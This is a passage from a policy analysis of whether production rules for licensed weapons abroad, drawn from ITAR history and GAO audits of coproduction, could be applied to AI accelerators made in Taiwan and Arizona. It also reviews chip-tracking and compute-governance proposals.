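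That is progress, but the processor dies in NVIDIA's newest platform, Rubin, need the 3nm process, which the first plant does not run. TSMC expects to begin mass production at its second Phoenix plant in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). By then, NVIDIA plans to be selling Rubin Ultra.

Packaging is a bigger obstacle. The first American-made Blackwell wafers, produced in October 2025, had to be flown to Taiwan because no plant in the United States could do TSMC's CoWoS packaging, Jacobs explains in *TSMC produces first Nvidia Blackwell GPU in the US*. Much of Arizona's output was still being flown there in April 2026, Jeong Mok-hee reports in *TSMC "美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축"* for Herald Business.

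Several projects should eventually shorten the route:

- Amkor is building a $7 billion packaging plant in Arizona and expects to start production in early 2028. In April it was still discussing technical details with TSMC.
- TSMC has started work on its own packaging plant in Arizona, which it wants to have running before 2029.
- GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers, the thin layer of wiring beneath the dies, for TSMC in the United States. It expects large-scale production at the start of 2028 under a $2 billion agreement described in The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement* (2026).

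TSMC also has a financial reason to open its Arizona packaging plant quickly. A chip sent to Taiwan for packaging can face a US tariff of at least 15% when it returns, according to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. The plant described in the report would offer CoWoS and a second method that stacks dies on top of one another.

### The cost of moving production

On 4 December 2026 President Trump attended a groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Phoenix campus. TSMC announced the site in 2020 as a single $12 billion project. It now plans to spend $265 billion there on ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. That is more than four times its capital budget for 2026, which it puts at $60 billion to $64 billion.

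TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) estimates that building and equipping one 2nm plant costs $25 billion to $35 billion. The $100 billion that TSMC added in July would pay for four plants at the low end of that range but fewer than three at the high end, and some of it has to cover packaging. TSMC has given no construction timetable for this addition and says the pace will depend on demand.

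Expansion takes skilled workers and time as well as money. Wei said in 2025 that he had told Trump it would be "very, very difficult" to complete an earlier $100 billion expansion in five years, because there were too few skilled workers. The first plant took more than four years from announcement to volume production.

These building costs do not show how much more an American-made chip costs to produce. TSMC's behaviour suggests that the difference is large enough to matter. The Biden administration awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for the first three plants. TSMC has also told Texas officials that a property-tax reduction would be a factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion plant there. But AI accelerators sell for so much that their makers could probably absorb a higher wafer cost more easily than most chip companies.

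### Which risks would American production remove?

Domestic production helps most against the loss of supply, but only if the whole supply chain is domestic. An accelerator needs dies, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits output. Suppose Arizona could make dies for 100,000 processors a month, but American plants could package only 20,000. A blockade of Taiwan would then limit output to 20,000 processors a month. According to published schedules, the United States will have little or no CoWoS packaging capacity until 2028. Even after that, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would come mainly from South Korea, and some substrates from Taiwan.

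The wafer plant would still be worth having first. If war cut off Taiwan, engineers could probably add packaging capacity faster than they could build a leading-edge fab, although they would need equipment that might be scarce.

The host country has a smaller effect on access. American police and courts could act directly against a thief or saboteur in Phoenix, and inspectors could visit without asking a foreign government. But an engineer in Arizona can photograph a screen as easily as the engineers who leaked TSMC's 2nm process did in Taiwan. Moving only some production to America would also leave the secrets in Taiwan while adding a second site with its own staff who understand the recipes, which gives spies more employees to approach.

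Diversion would hardly change, because smugglers already buy many of their servers inside the United States.

### Does shared production bind allies?

There is also a political argument against moving all chip production to the United States. Many Taiwanese believe that the island's chip industry protects it, because the United States and other countries depend on it too much to let Taiwan fall. They call this the "silicon shield". On this view, each plant that TSMC builds in Arizona gives the United States slightly less reason to defend Taiwan.

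A similar argument applies to the United States, which does not control every important step in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the newest chips require. Allied companies that make money from American designs have a reason to follow American export controls. Lee warns that Washington can squander this goodwill if it asks Korean firms for investment while restricting their plants in China that help pay for it.

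The 2026 trade agreement with Taiwan offers some support for the idea, since mutual dependence evidently gave each side something to offer. Taiwan promised to align with American export controls, as Supply Chain Dive reports. In a related memorandum, Washington offered Taiwan preferential treatment in its semiconductor tariffs, taking account of Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment", according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

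But Taiwan made that promise while the United States was pressing it to move factories across the Pacific, so relocation and cooperation can coexist for a time. Taiwan's chipmakers would still want American customers after the Arizona factories reached full size. It is harder to predict whether an American president would accept the same risks to defend the island. The military and political reasons for doing so would remain, but protecting the chip supply would be a weaker reason.

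## How are weapons licensed for production abroad?

Allied factories have made American-designed weapons for decades. LMI's *Armaments Coproduction at a Crossroads*, a post-Cold War study, counted more than 140 weapon systems that the US government had let foreign factories make, in whole or in part, over three decades. The State Department regulates this work under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An American company needs approval before it shares production know-how, and the approval can specify what the factory makes, how much, where and for whom.

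### Agreements and purchase orders

The State Department's *22 CFR Part 124* sets the rules for licensing weapons production abroad. It covers "defense articles", which are the weapons, parts and technical data on an official munitions list, and "defense services", which include helping a foreign company design, make or repair such an article. An American company needs approval from State's licensing office, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), before providing that help, even if everything its engineers plan to explain is already public.

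A *manufacturing license agreement* lets a foreign company make a defence article abroad with American know-how. A *technical assistance agreement* covers help or technical data without the right to manufacture. An American missile company would need a manufacturing license agreement before a Japanese firm could build its missile for Japan's armed forces. If its engineers were only helping a Japanese shipyard fit the missile to a ship, a technical assistance agreement would be enough.

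In *offshore procurement*, an American company has a foreign supplier make something and send it back. DDTC can authorise this with an ordinary export licence for the drawings. The supplier gains no rights in the data, may use it only for that order, and may share it only with subcontractors in the same country. It must return or destroy the data afterwards, and every finished article must go to the American buyer or to a US government agency. The licence may cover only the data needed for "build-to-print" work, in which the supplier works from finished drawings and doesn't learn how to design the article.

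### What a manufacturing agreement must say

The American company sends DDTC the proposed agreement with a letter explaining it. These are the main terms:

| Subject | Required term |
|---|---|
| Products | The agreement identifies each defence article that the factory will make or receive, for example by military designation |
| Know-how | It describes the data, assistance and manufacturing rights that the factory will get |
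| Duration | It states how long it lasts |
| Countries | It names every country where the foreign company may make, process or sell the article |
| Customers | The foreign company may sell only to governments of the licensed countries, and to firms buying under contract with them, unless Washington approves another buyer |
| Retransfer | Nobody may pass the data, or anything made from it, to another foreign person without authorisation |
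| Sublicences | Any sublicence repeats all the clauses that refer to the US government |
| Reports | One of the companies reports sales and transfers to State every year, by quantity, type, dollar value and recipient |
| Invoices | Sales documents warn the buyer not to resell the article without American approval, even inside another product |

An applicant can ask to leave out a term it considers irrelevant, but must give its reasons. Once DDTC approves the agreement, the American company can generally send unclassified technical data within the agreement's scope without a separate licence for each file. DDTC must also approve any change of scope, including an upgrade or extension. If an amendment changes only the delivery schedule, the company just has to send DDTC a copy within 30 days.

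The government clauses remain binding after the agreement ends. The factory and its trained staff will still be there, so a contract that controlled them only while the two companies cooperated would offer little protection.

Stricter terms apply to *significant military equipment*, the more dangerous items on the munitions list. The American applicant and the foreign company must sign a Nontransfer and Use Certificate (form DSP-83), in which they promise not to pass the equipment on without approval. The final user must also sign one before receiving the equipment. If the agreement involves classified articles, the foreign government normally has to sign as well or give the same assurances in a diplomatic note.

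Congress also receives notice before DDTC approves the manufacture of significant military equipment abroad, whatever the value of the deal. DDTC must then wait at least 15 days if the agreement involves NATO, one of its members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea. The minimum is 30 days for anywhere else, including Taiwan. Congress can block the export by passing a joint resolution. In an emergency, the government can skip the waiting period.

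### Who counts the weapons?

A production limit is of little use if nobody knows how many weapons the factory has made, a problem that Section 124.4(b) addresses. The American company must file the signed agreement within 30 days after it takes effect, with a written statement that names the foreign parties, describes the articles, estimates their quantity and value, and sets out any restrictions on transfers to third parties.

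The statement must also cover verification. Some agreements let American officials check how many articles the factory produced and where they went. If an agreement doesn't, the company must describe "alternative measures and controls" that will enforce the limits on quantities and transfers.

A company can therefore make a lawful agreement that gives the United States no right to inspect the factory. Section 124.4(b) does not list acceptable alternatives or set a minimum standard for them. DDTC also receives the statement only after it has approved the agreement. It can raise verification earlier, while reviewing the draft, and make access a condition of approval, but the section does not require it to do so.

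One alternative to inspection is to withhold a component. If each missile needs an American guidance unit and the United States has shipped 200 of them, the foreign factory can complete no more than 200 missiles unless it finds a substitute. The Pentagon gave South Korea a list of items for its licensed fighter aircraft that South Korea had to buy from the United States rather than make, according to *U.S.-Korea Fighter Coproduction Program*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). This method restricts how many finished weapons a factory can make but doesn't stop anyone from selling them without permission, as GAO's *Military Coproduction* (1989) pointed out.

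The government supervises some satellite launches abroad more closely than ordinary manufacturing license agreements, which do not automatically place Pentagon monitors in the factory. If an American company sends a satellite covered by the ITAR for launch in a country that is neither in NATO nor a major non-NATO ally, the Pentagon must first approve a plan for controlling the technology. The company must tell the Pentagon in advance about every meeting with the foreign party. Pentagon monitors cover the technical discussions, the preparation of the satellite and the launch, and the company pays their full cost.

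### End-use checks

The US State Department checks some commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. Officials may investigate a foreign buyer before the department issues a licence, before the goods leave, or after they arrive. In fiscal 2025 the department began checks on more than 390 authorisations or applications in 82 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of its annual report. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases, while in nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed.

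The 27% figure does not measure the rate of diversion. State uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks, so the sample leans towards suspicious parties. An unfavourable result may also mean only that somebody didn't answer. In fiscal 2022, 67 of 226 closed checks were unfavourable, but the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that State had documented no diversion and only three unauthorised reexports or retransfers. Nor can a check on one buyer establish a factory's total output.

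The Pentagon runs a separate programme, Golden Sentry, to check on weapons that the US government itself supplies to foreign governments. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), military staff at American embassies make at least one routine check each quarter, often during a visit for another purpose. For more sensitive weapons, they inspect the storage site every year and count the stock by serial number. One official told GAO that he always examined the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, looked for signs of tampering.

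These counts are much stronger evidence than a buyer's certificate, but they require access to storage sites, and fighting or host-government restrictions kept some American staff away. Since 2022 the Pentagon has let partners in hostile areas count their own stock and report the results.

### The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom

Since September 2024, section 126.7 of the ITAR has allowed approved companies in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom to exchange many defence articles, data and services without a licence or an agreement approved by the State Department. The exemption excludes a list of sensitive technologies, and the foreign companies must be "authorized users", meaning the governments have vetted them. Export Compliance Daily reported that a State Department official expected the number of these companies to rise sharply by the end of the year.

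The standard retransfer clause now allows transfers under section 126.7 of the State Department rules without further approval. The version in the April 2024 edition didn't mention that section.

The exemption for Australia and Britain replaces a review of each deal with a review of the companies involved. This is faster, and the two countries are among the most trustworthy partners the United States has. But if the companies don't need a manufacturing license agreement, State may never receive the production estimate and verification statement that section 124.4(b) would otherwise require. State still learns of the most important cases, because a company that uses an exemption to have significant military equipment made abroad must notify DDTC and send it the signed contract and a completed DSP-83.

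### M-16 rifles in South Korea

South Korea's production of the M-16 rifle strained many of these controls, as GAO's *U.S.-Korea Coproduction* (1988) describes. *Coproduction* is an arrangement between two countries for one to make the other's weapon, often under both a government agreement and a commercial licence. In the late 1960s South Korea wanted modern rifles and a small-arms industry to match North Korea's. Colt, the American manufacturer, preferred to sell finished rifles, but the Pentagon encouraged it to license production instead.

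In March 1971 the American and Korean governments signed a memorandum of understanding. It fixed the total number of rifles that Korea could make, counting spare parts as the equivalent number of rifles, and barred transfers to third parties without American consent. It also authorised $42 million in American credit. Colt and the Korean defence ministry signed commercial agreements covering royalties, training and know-how. The plant was producing rifles by the end of 1974. Colt itself made only about 12 of the rifle's 124 parts and bought the rest from some 70 suppliers, but Korea gained the ability to make all of them, so Washington could not limit output by withholding a part.

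Korea had already made more rifles than the original limit allowed by July 1979, when Colt's licence first permitted a higher number. The governments had agreed to one increase 21 months before Colt amended its licence to match, so the company that was supposed to manage the programme was working from out-of-date terms. According to Korea's own figures, by the end of 1982 it had also passed the higher limit in the amended memorandum.

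GAO could not establish how many rifles Korea made after that because the defence ministry did not provide full production data for 1983 to 1987. By then the ministry had stopped paying royalties because some of Colt's patents had expired, and the resulting dispute had ended the commercial licence. The ministry argued that the production limits no longer applied. Korean officials later told the Pentagon that ending a commercial contract did not cancel an agreement between governments, but they did not address the M-16 limits. The memorandum entitled each government to access facilities where necessary for the programme's success, but it did not expressly require Korea to open its production records. Korea interpreted the access provision narrowly.

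The US government had no independent figures on Korea's M-16 production. The US Army's liaison officer got production data from Colt and the American military mission in Seoul, and both relied on numbers the Korean government had volunteered. GAO's testimony to Congress, *U.S.-Korea M-16 Rifle Coproduction Program* (1988), reported that the liaison officers had concentrated on helping Korea produce rifles successfully. Officials at State and the Pentagon said managing the programme was not their responsibility. One director at the mission saw no major difficulty with extra rifles as long as Korea used them itself.

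Some M-16s made in Korea were exported even though Washington had refused every Korean request to export them. In January 1982 the Korean government handed the plant to a private company, Daewoo Precision Industries, despite American worries that this would lead to unauthorised exports. In September 1983 Daewoo agreed to sell 12,500 spare parts to an American firm for about $127,000. Colt, a commercial rival, went to court and stopped the delivery. GAO established that rifles from another sale that year did reach a buyer, and it found no evidence that the State Department had formally protested. Defense and customs officials told GAO that such shipments were extremely hard to detect, because an exporter could easily list rifle parts as sewing machine parts.

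An automatic rifle counts as significant military equipment, so a similar agreement today would require notice to Congress and signed DSP-83 certificates. Colt would have to file an estimate of the production quantity and explain how it could be verified. The clauses would clearly remain in force after the commercial dispute. These terms would have made Korea's breach harder to dispute, but they would not necessarily have put an American inspector in the plant.

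### Unauthorised sales elsewhere

Auditors had warned about weak monitoring well before the Korean case. GAO (1975) counted 33 coproduction agreements since 1960, worth $9.8 billion, and another 387 licensing arrangements between companies. The contracts restricted sales to third countries, but the government had no formal procedure for detecting such sales. Officials said no significant transfer had occurred or could occur without their noticing.

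Under a 1959 helicopter agreement, the State Department approved a sales territory covering almost the whole world outside the communist bloc. In 1966, as politics in the Middle East changed, it asked the foreign manufacturer to accept a list of specific countries instead, and the manufacturer refused for three years. Reports of possible sales to India and Egypt followed in the early 1970s. In GAO's view, the manufacturer was acting against the spirit of the agreement but had not broken its terms. The U.S. government had given up its control over such sales when it approved the original territory.

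After the M-16 review, GAO examined 18 coproduction programmes around the world and found unauthorised third-party sales in five of them (*U.S. Management of Military Coproduction Programs Worldwide*, 1989). The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for other programmes, but it suggests the Korean case was not isolated. State usually responded with a diplomatic protest. Both State and the Pentagon thought suspending the credit that allies used to buy American weapons was too severe, so a country that broke the rules could expect to keep this credit, its main benefit.

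The United States also accepted weaker terms in some agreements before production began because it wanted to cooperate. A 1981 GAO review of weapons being developed jointly with European allies found that the United States had made its largest concessions on exports where it hoped to gain the most from the partnership.

Know-how is even harder to control. Japan had a licence to produce 88 F-15 fighters. GAO's *U.S. Military Aircraft Coproduction With Japan* (1989) found that licensed production had expanded Japan's aircraft workforce and technological base, and had given the country advanced technology with commercial uses. Japan broke no rule by benefiting, and it had wanted the programme largely to help its industry.

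### Did the audits lead to better control?

According to GAO's page for *Military Coproduction*, the Pentagon adopted two of the five recommendations it received from GAO in 1989. It amended its management manual to cover verifying production quantities, and using other controls where a partner would not accept verification. It also told the military services to include compliance in their regular status reports. But it declined to update its binding directive, and it set no criteria for ending American oversight of old programmes. Congress did not act on GAO's suggestion to require notice of every coproduction memorandum.

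Some later agreements were better. GAO's *U.S.-Korea Fighter Coproduction Program* (1991) concluded that the Pentagon had generally improved the memorandum for F-16 production in South Korea but still hadn't properly settled which parts Korea could make for several of the aircraft's systems. The ITAR now contain much the same choice between verification and alternative controls as the Pentagon's manual. The wording of section 124.4 dates from December 1997, according to the State Department (2003) edition.

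Better terms help only if officials use the information they produce. GAO's *Export Controls* (1994) found that State was not routinely collecting or reviewing the annual sales reports from manufacturing agreements, and that its agreement files were in disarray. State blamed a shortage of staff. The lapse is serious because these reports may be the only regular account of where a licensed factory's products go. Without routine review, State could have missed a forbidden sale even if the company reported it.

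Poor records were still a problem three decades later. State received 8,547 voluntary disclosures of possible ITAR violations in fiscal years 2013 to 2021, about 950 a year, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2023). The department could not readily say how many involved defence services, which include help to foreign manufacturers.

The 2025 audit covered weapons supplied by the US government, so it doesn't directly test how State supervises commercially licensed factories. But it does show how the department handled reports of possible violations. In February 2025 the Pentagon's tracking system listed 158 incidents, most of them from 2019 onwards. State was still investigating 53 of them, 23 of which had been open for more than three years. Of the 105 closed cases, 43 had no recorded finding. In one of those 43, an adversary had reportedly obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracking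 system included the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated.

GAO also chose 12 incidents, each involving a different country, to examine closely. State could not produce any record of its findings or actions for ten of them. U.S. officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries while the investigations were under way. The law lets the United States cut off a partner that substantially violates its agreements, but officials can hardly consider doing so if they don't know whether a violation took place.

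GAO made six recommendations, including that State define which incidents embassies should report, set deadlines for investigations and record the results. State agreed with all six, but GAO still listed them all as open in June 2026.

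## Which weapons-production rules could be applied to AI chips?

American law already treats some chips as weapons. If a defence contractor designs a processor for a missile, the State Department controls it under the ITAR, and the contractor needs the department's approval before a foreign factory can make it. Commercial accelerators are dual-use goods under the EAR, and NVIDIA can usually send a new design to TSMC without a licence. Several of the ITAR's production terms would suit accelerators too, but moving accelerators onto the weapons list would apply every term, including some that a commercial industry could hardly work with.

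### When does a chip count as a weapon?

An exporter checks State's munitions list first and turns to the Commerce Department's list only if the item isn't on it, according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs*. Most of the chip entries in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, depend on what someone made the chip for. They include:

- custom chips and programmable chips that someone has programmed for a defence article;
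- multichip modules, which hold several dies, if their layout is specially designed for a defence article;
- parts that are classified, or that engineers are developing with classified information.

A blank programmable chip is not on the ITAR's munitions list, but it falls under those rules once a missile maker programs it for a missile. If the maker instead programs it for a less sensitive military item in the Commerce list's "600 series", Commerce controls the chip under entry 3A611.

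The definition of "specially designed" matters for Rubin because it packages several dies together. eCFR's *Specially designed* normally covers any part for use in a defence article. It excludes parts developed with the knowledge that they would go into both listed weapons and other products, and general-purpose parts developed with no particular product in mind. The developer must prove this with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. NVIDIA should have many such documents, since it advertises the processor to cloud companies.

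Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, military or civilian use after export is not by itself a factor in how an item is classified. A Rubin rack in an air force's data centre is therefore still a dual-use product, although Commerce may refuse to license the sale.

State could change this by adding an entry based on performance. It already lists some microwave chips for radar this way. Among other criteria, such a chip must have a peak power output above this limit, where *f* is its maximum operating frequency in gigahertz:

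Power in watts > 505.62 ÷ f²

At 10 gigahertz, the limit is about 5.1 watts. An entry for accelerators could similarly set a limit on total processing performance, which would apply however NVIDIA planned to market a chip.

State can also act before it amends the list, by finding that a product gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage" and placing it in a holding category, Category XXI. According to eCFR, State must consider what the product can do and how other countries control it. An accelerator's performance might well meet the standard, but other countries' controls would probably count against listing it, because the allies that make chips regulate them as dual-use goods. Congress could settle the matter by law, as it did for satellites in 1998.

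### The two systems, term by term

| Term | Weapon made under an ITAR agreement | Accelerator made in an allied country | Could AI-chip rules copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the factory | State approves an agreement with a named foreign company | No general approval of foundries; BIS approves packaging companies to certify transistor counts | Partly there |
| Permitted territory | The agreement names each country of manufacture and sale | Country groups decide which shipments need a licence | Already there in another form |
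| Quantity limits | The company estimates output, and some agreements set a cap | None on production; a cap on some sales to China | Missing, and hard to copy |
| Retransfer | Any new user, use or country needs approval | Certain users, uses and countries need a licence | Already there, but narrower |
| Sublicensing | Each sublicence repeats the government's clauses | No general equivalent | Missing, but easy to copy |
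| Reporting | Yearly, by quantity, type, value and recipient | Quarterly for some designers' orders; monthly for some sales abroad | Partly there |
| Inspection | The agreement allows verification, or the company describes other controls | Some checks on buyers; no general right to enter the plant | Missing, and needs the host's consent |
| Notice to Congress | At least 15 or 30 days before approval, for the more dangerous items | None | Missing, and needs a new law to be binding |

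Most of the gaps are in the rules for factories. BIS has spent several years writing rules on who may order and receive accelerators, but the United States imposes few conditions on how a Taiwanese plant operates when it makes them for an approved American designer. Foreign-owned plants in China face more conditions, because their annual licences limit the equipment they can install.

The ITAR's offshore procurement rules may be a better model for a foundry than a manufacturing license agreement, which lets a foreign company make a weapon and sell it, usually to its own government. TSMC makes Rubin to NVIDIA's order and has no right to sell it to anyone else. The procurement rules' limits on how a supplier uses drawings would fit a chip layout fairly well. However, the requirement to deliver to the American buyer would not fit, because a Taiwanese assembler may ship a rack straight to Germany.

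The EAR can also cover some chips that the ITAR might not. The ITAR's retransfer clause covers American data and things made from it. If engineers in Taiwan designed an accelerator without American data and TSMC made it on American machines, the ITAR might not cover it, but the EAR's foreign direct product rule would. Reclassifying AI chips under the ITAR could therefore leave BIS running a second system for foreign designs.

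### Tracking chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for stricter treatment, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that both chips and uranium are hard to produce and that quantity matters for both. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used on an AI model and its scores on standard tests. Inspectors can also count chips, which they cannot do with algorithms.

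Under their plan, a seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with good records could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. If an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, someone would have to verify its disposal. Software built into the chips could check their location or require periodic authorisation, though the three authors don't expect it to stop all smuggling.

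Their main concern is terrorists and small hostile states. They suggest that Washington encourage China to guard its own chips, much as it wanted Russia to keep track of nuclear material. Current American controls aim to exclude China itself as a buyer, so extending the plan to Chinese chips would require a different kind of diplomacy.

The comparison with uranium is weaker on quantity. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material a bomb needs and can design their counts to detect the loss of that much. Nobody can name an equivalent number of accelerators. A few hundred might be enough to run a dangerous model but far too few to train a leading one. Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on computing power out of date, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) acknowledges. The paper's plan includes caps on chip production, but its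 aim is to make it possible to pause AI development, which is much more ambitious than stopping theft or smuggling.

Tracking that starts with the seller would also miss a die that disappears from a packaging plant before NVIDIA has a processor to sell. The disposal rule could help if it required plants to prove that they destroyed faulty dies, as owners would have to do for old processors.

### An agreement among chip-producing states

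*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't accept international safeguards. Under the agreement, a country could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if a new international agency had found that the country regulated advanced AI properly.

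The first step would be a register of chips, each with its own identity. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A chain of custody would record every later holder, and the last recorded holder would be responsible if a chip went missing. Inspectors would check chips at random, from chip plants to data centres. A sample would be enough, because training a leading model takes so many chips that it would probably reveal a large diversion.

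The proposal relies on there being few companies that make these chips. Each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have between one and three. The agreement would need active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave most of the chip industry unaffected, because the best AI chips make up less than 1% of chips made at 7nm or below.

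Belfield sees three drawbacks: more reason to smuggle chips or build a rival supply chain, resentment in countries such as the United Arab Emirates that could lose access to chips, and further tension with China. Belfield plays down the smuggling risk by describing diversion as small. That is harder to accept now that Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted through 2025. More smuggling strengthens the case for a register, but also means many chips would be missing from it at the start.

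The random inspections are the most useful part for a foreign factory, because Taiwan and South Korea could give inspectors a right of entry by joining such an agreement. Both governments would presumably want inspectors to visit American plants too.

*AI is for Allies* (Hochberg and Gomez, 2024) proposes selling modern AI hardware only to close allies and cutting off any state caught reselling it to an adversary. It draws on the history of Atoms for Peace, an American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to about 30 countries, and argues that many of them mainly wanted weapons. Fewer buyers would be easier to monitor, but American policy has since moved in the opposite direction, with approval of large sales to the United Arab Emirates and some to China.

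### Arms-sale review for chips

Congress has considered borrowing one part of the weapons rules for AI chips, congressional review of sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing chips such as NVIDIA's H200 for China or another listed adversary. Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act* justifies this by listing military uses of the chips, including command systems, cyber operations and nuclear weapons development. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) describes a Senate version that followed in April.

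Congress's formal power to block an arms sale is weak. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales in 50 years without stopping one, because a president can veto the resolution. Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale informally 20 to 40 days beforehand, and generally waits if a senior member objects. It doesn't have to wait, however, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms for Israel despite an objection. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, doubts that the same habit of cooperation would develop around chips while the administration opposes the bill.

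For more powerful chips, the bill goes further than the arms-sale rules and forbids all licences to adversaries, with no emergency waiver. Khawam would prefer review for these chips too, because a review process can adapt as technology changes, while a ban stays until Congress repeals it.

None of this would close the gap in the table. The ITAR require notice before an American company has certain weapons made abroad, but the bill covers sales of finished chips to adversaries, so Congress would still receive no notice if NVIDIA moved production to a new country.

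### Volume, customers and allies

The ITAR suit products that factories make slowly and sell to governments. Japan's licence for the F-15 covered 88 aircraft, while a single carrier of Rubin wafers holds about 1,500 dies. That volume might be manageable, since computers can track serial numbers, but approving changes would be harder. The State Department must approve an amendment before a licensed factory makes an upgraded weapon. NVIDIA plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra after about a year, and engineers often revise a chip's masks between generations to fix faults. NVIDIA would also need approval before its staff helped SK Hynix or Amkor solve a production problem.

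The ITAR's rule limiting customers mainly to governments and their contractors fits AI chips even less well, because most accelerators go to private cloud and AI companies. The State Department could approve those buyers, but it would then have to review much of the world's computing industry, and the office responsible has struggled to read the reports it already receives from weapons factories.

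Allied governments might object as well. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom caused frequent quarrels and didn't keep important technology from the Soviet Union, although conditions for cooperation were better than they are now. In 1987, American analysts found unexpectedly advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Companies in Japan and Norway, both CoCom members, had supplied the equipment to machine them. The article warns that as a list of controlled goods grows, enforcement weakens and partners have more reason to defect. Accelerators are already controlled, so reclassifying them would not lengthen the list much, but it would require allies to enforce weapons rules on one of their most valuable civilian industries.

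Foreign companies might also respond by removing American content. *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that Turkey built its own drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. The comparison is loose, because a new drone maker can buy many of its parts on the open market, while a new rival to NVIDIA would need a leading-edge foundry and scarce memory. The think tank's other main example, commercial satellites, is a closer comparison.

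### What happened to commercial satellites

Satellites were on the US weapons list for most of the period from 1976 to 1996, when the government moved commercial ones to the Commerce Department's control. Congress put them back on the list from 1999, after two failed launches on Chinese rockets. Insurers had wanted to know why the rockets failed, and experts from the American satellite makers Hughes and Loral had helped Chinese engineers investigate. No US official sat on the review committee for the second failure. US officials feared that the advice had also helped China's missile programme, and the government fined both companies heavily. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's control in 2014.

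American manufacturers lost market share soon after the 1999 change, though estimates vary:

- A 2007 government study put the American share of satellite manufacturing at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05, according to Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*.
- The Space Review gives an average of 83% before the change and 50% after it.
- An industry study in Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* found a fall of 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45%.

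The starting points are so far apart that the studies were probably measuring different things, but all three show a steep fall.

Companies also reported lost business. Respondents to the 2007 study blamed problems with ITAR licences for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales in 2003–06. That was 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. In a later government survey, 257 companies said that American controls had led foreign customers to avoid American parts or design them out. From 2002 the French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, which could be launched on a Chinese rocket without American permission.

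Hoffner disputes that the ITAR caused most of the fall in market share. The technology crash and the 2001 recession followed soon after the rule change, and several American satellite companies, including Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt around that time. Europe and China also had their own reasons to build satellites. The American share then recovered to 69% in 2013, while the ITAR still applied. The trade expert William Reinsch had earlier told Satellite Today that the share was "permanently lost" (*Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011).

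The timing supports Hoffner on this point. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, and satellites usually launch at least three years after they are ordered. If the study behind the 45% figure counted launches, most of the satellites launched in 2000 must have been ordered before the rule changed. The same delay means the record share in 2013 came from orders placed several years earlier, when the ITAR also applied.

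Alcatel's successor, Thales, had abandoned the ITAR-free satellite range by 2013, and the State Department found that the bestselling model had contained American parts all along, because some suppliers had not applied for licences. The companies that complained about the ITAR had an interest in looser rules, but even Hoffner accepts that the cost of licensing held back the commercial market. The Space Review reports that Chinese operators stopped choosing satellites subject to American controls and bought European ones. The evidence suggests that American companies lost sales because of the ITAR, particularly to customers linked to China, but that the rules explain only part of the fall in their market share.

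When Congress allowed commercial satellites off the weapons list, it kept the ban on selling them to China, and BIS created special entries on the Commerce list to maintain that ban. A product can therefore face an arms embargo without being legally classified as a weapon. The EAR already impose much the same restriction on the best AI chips.

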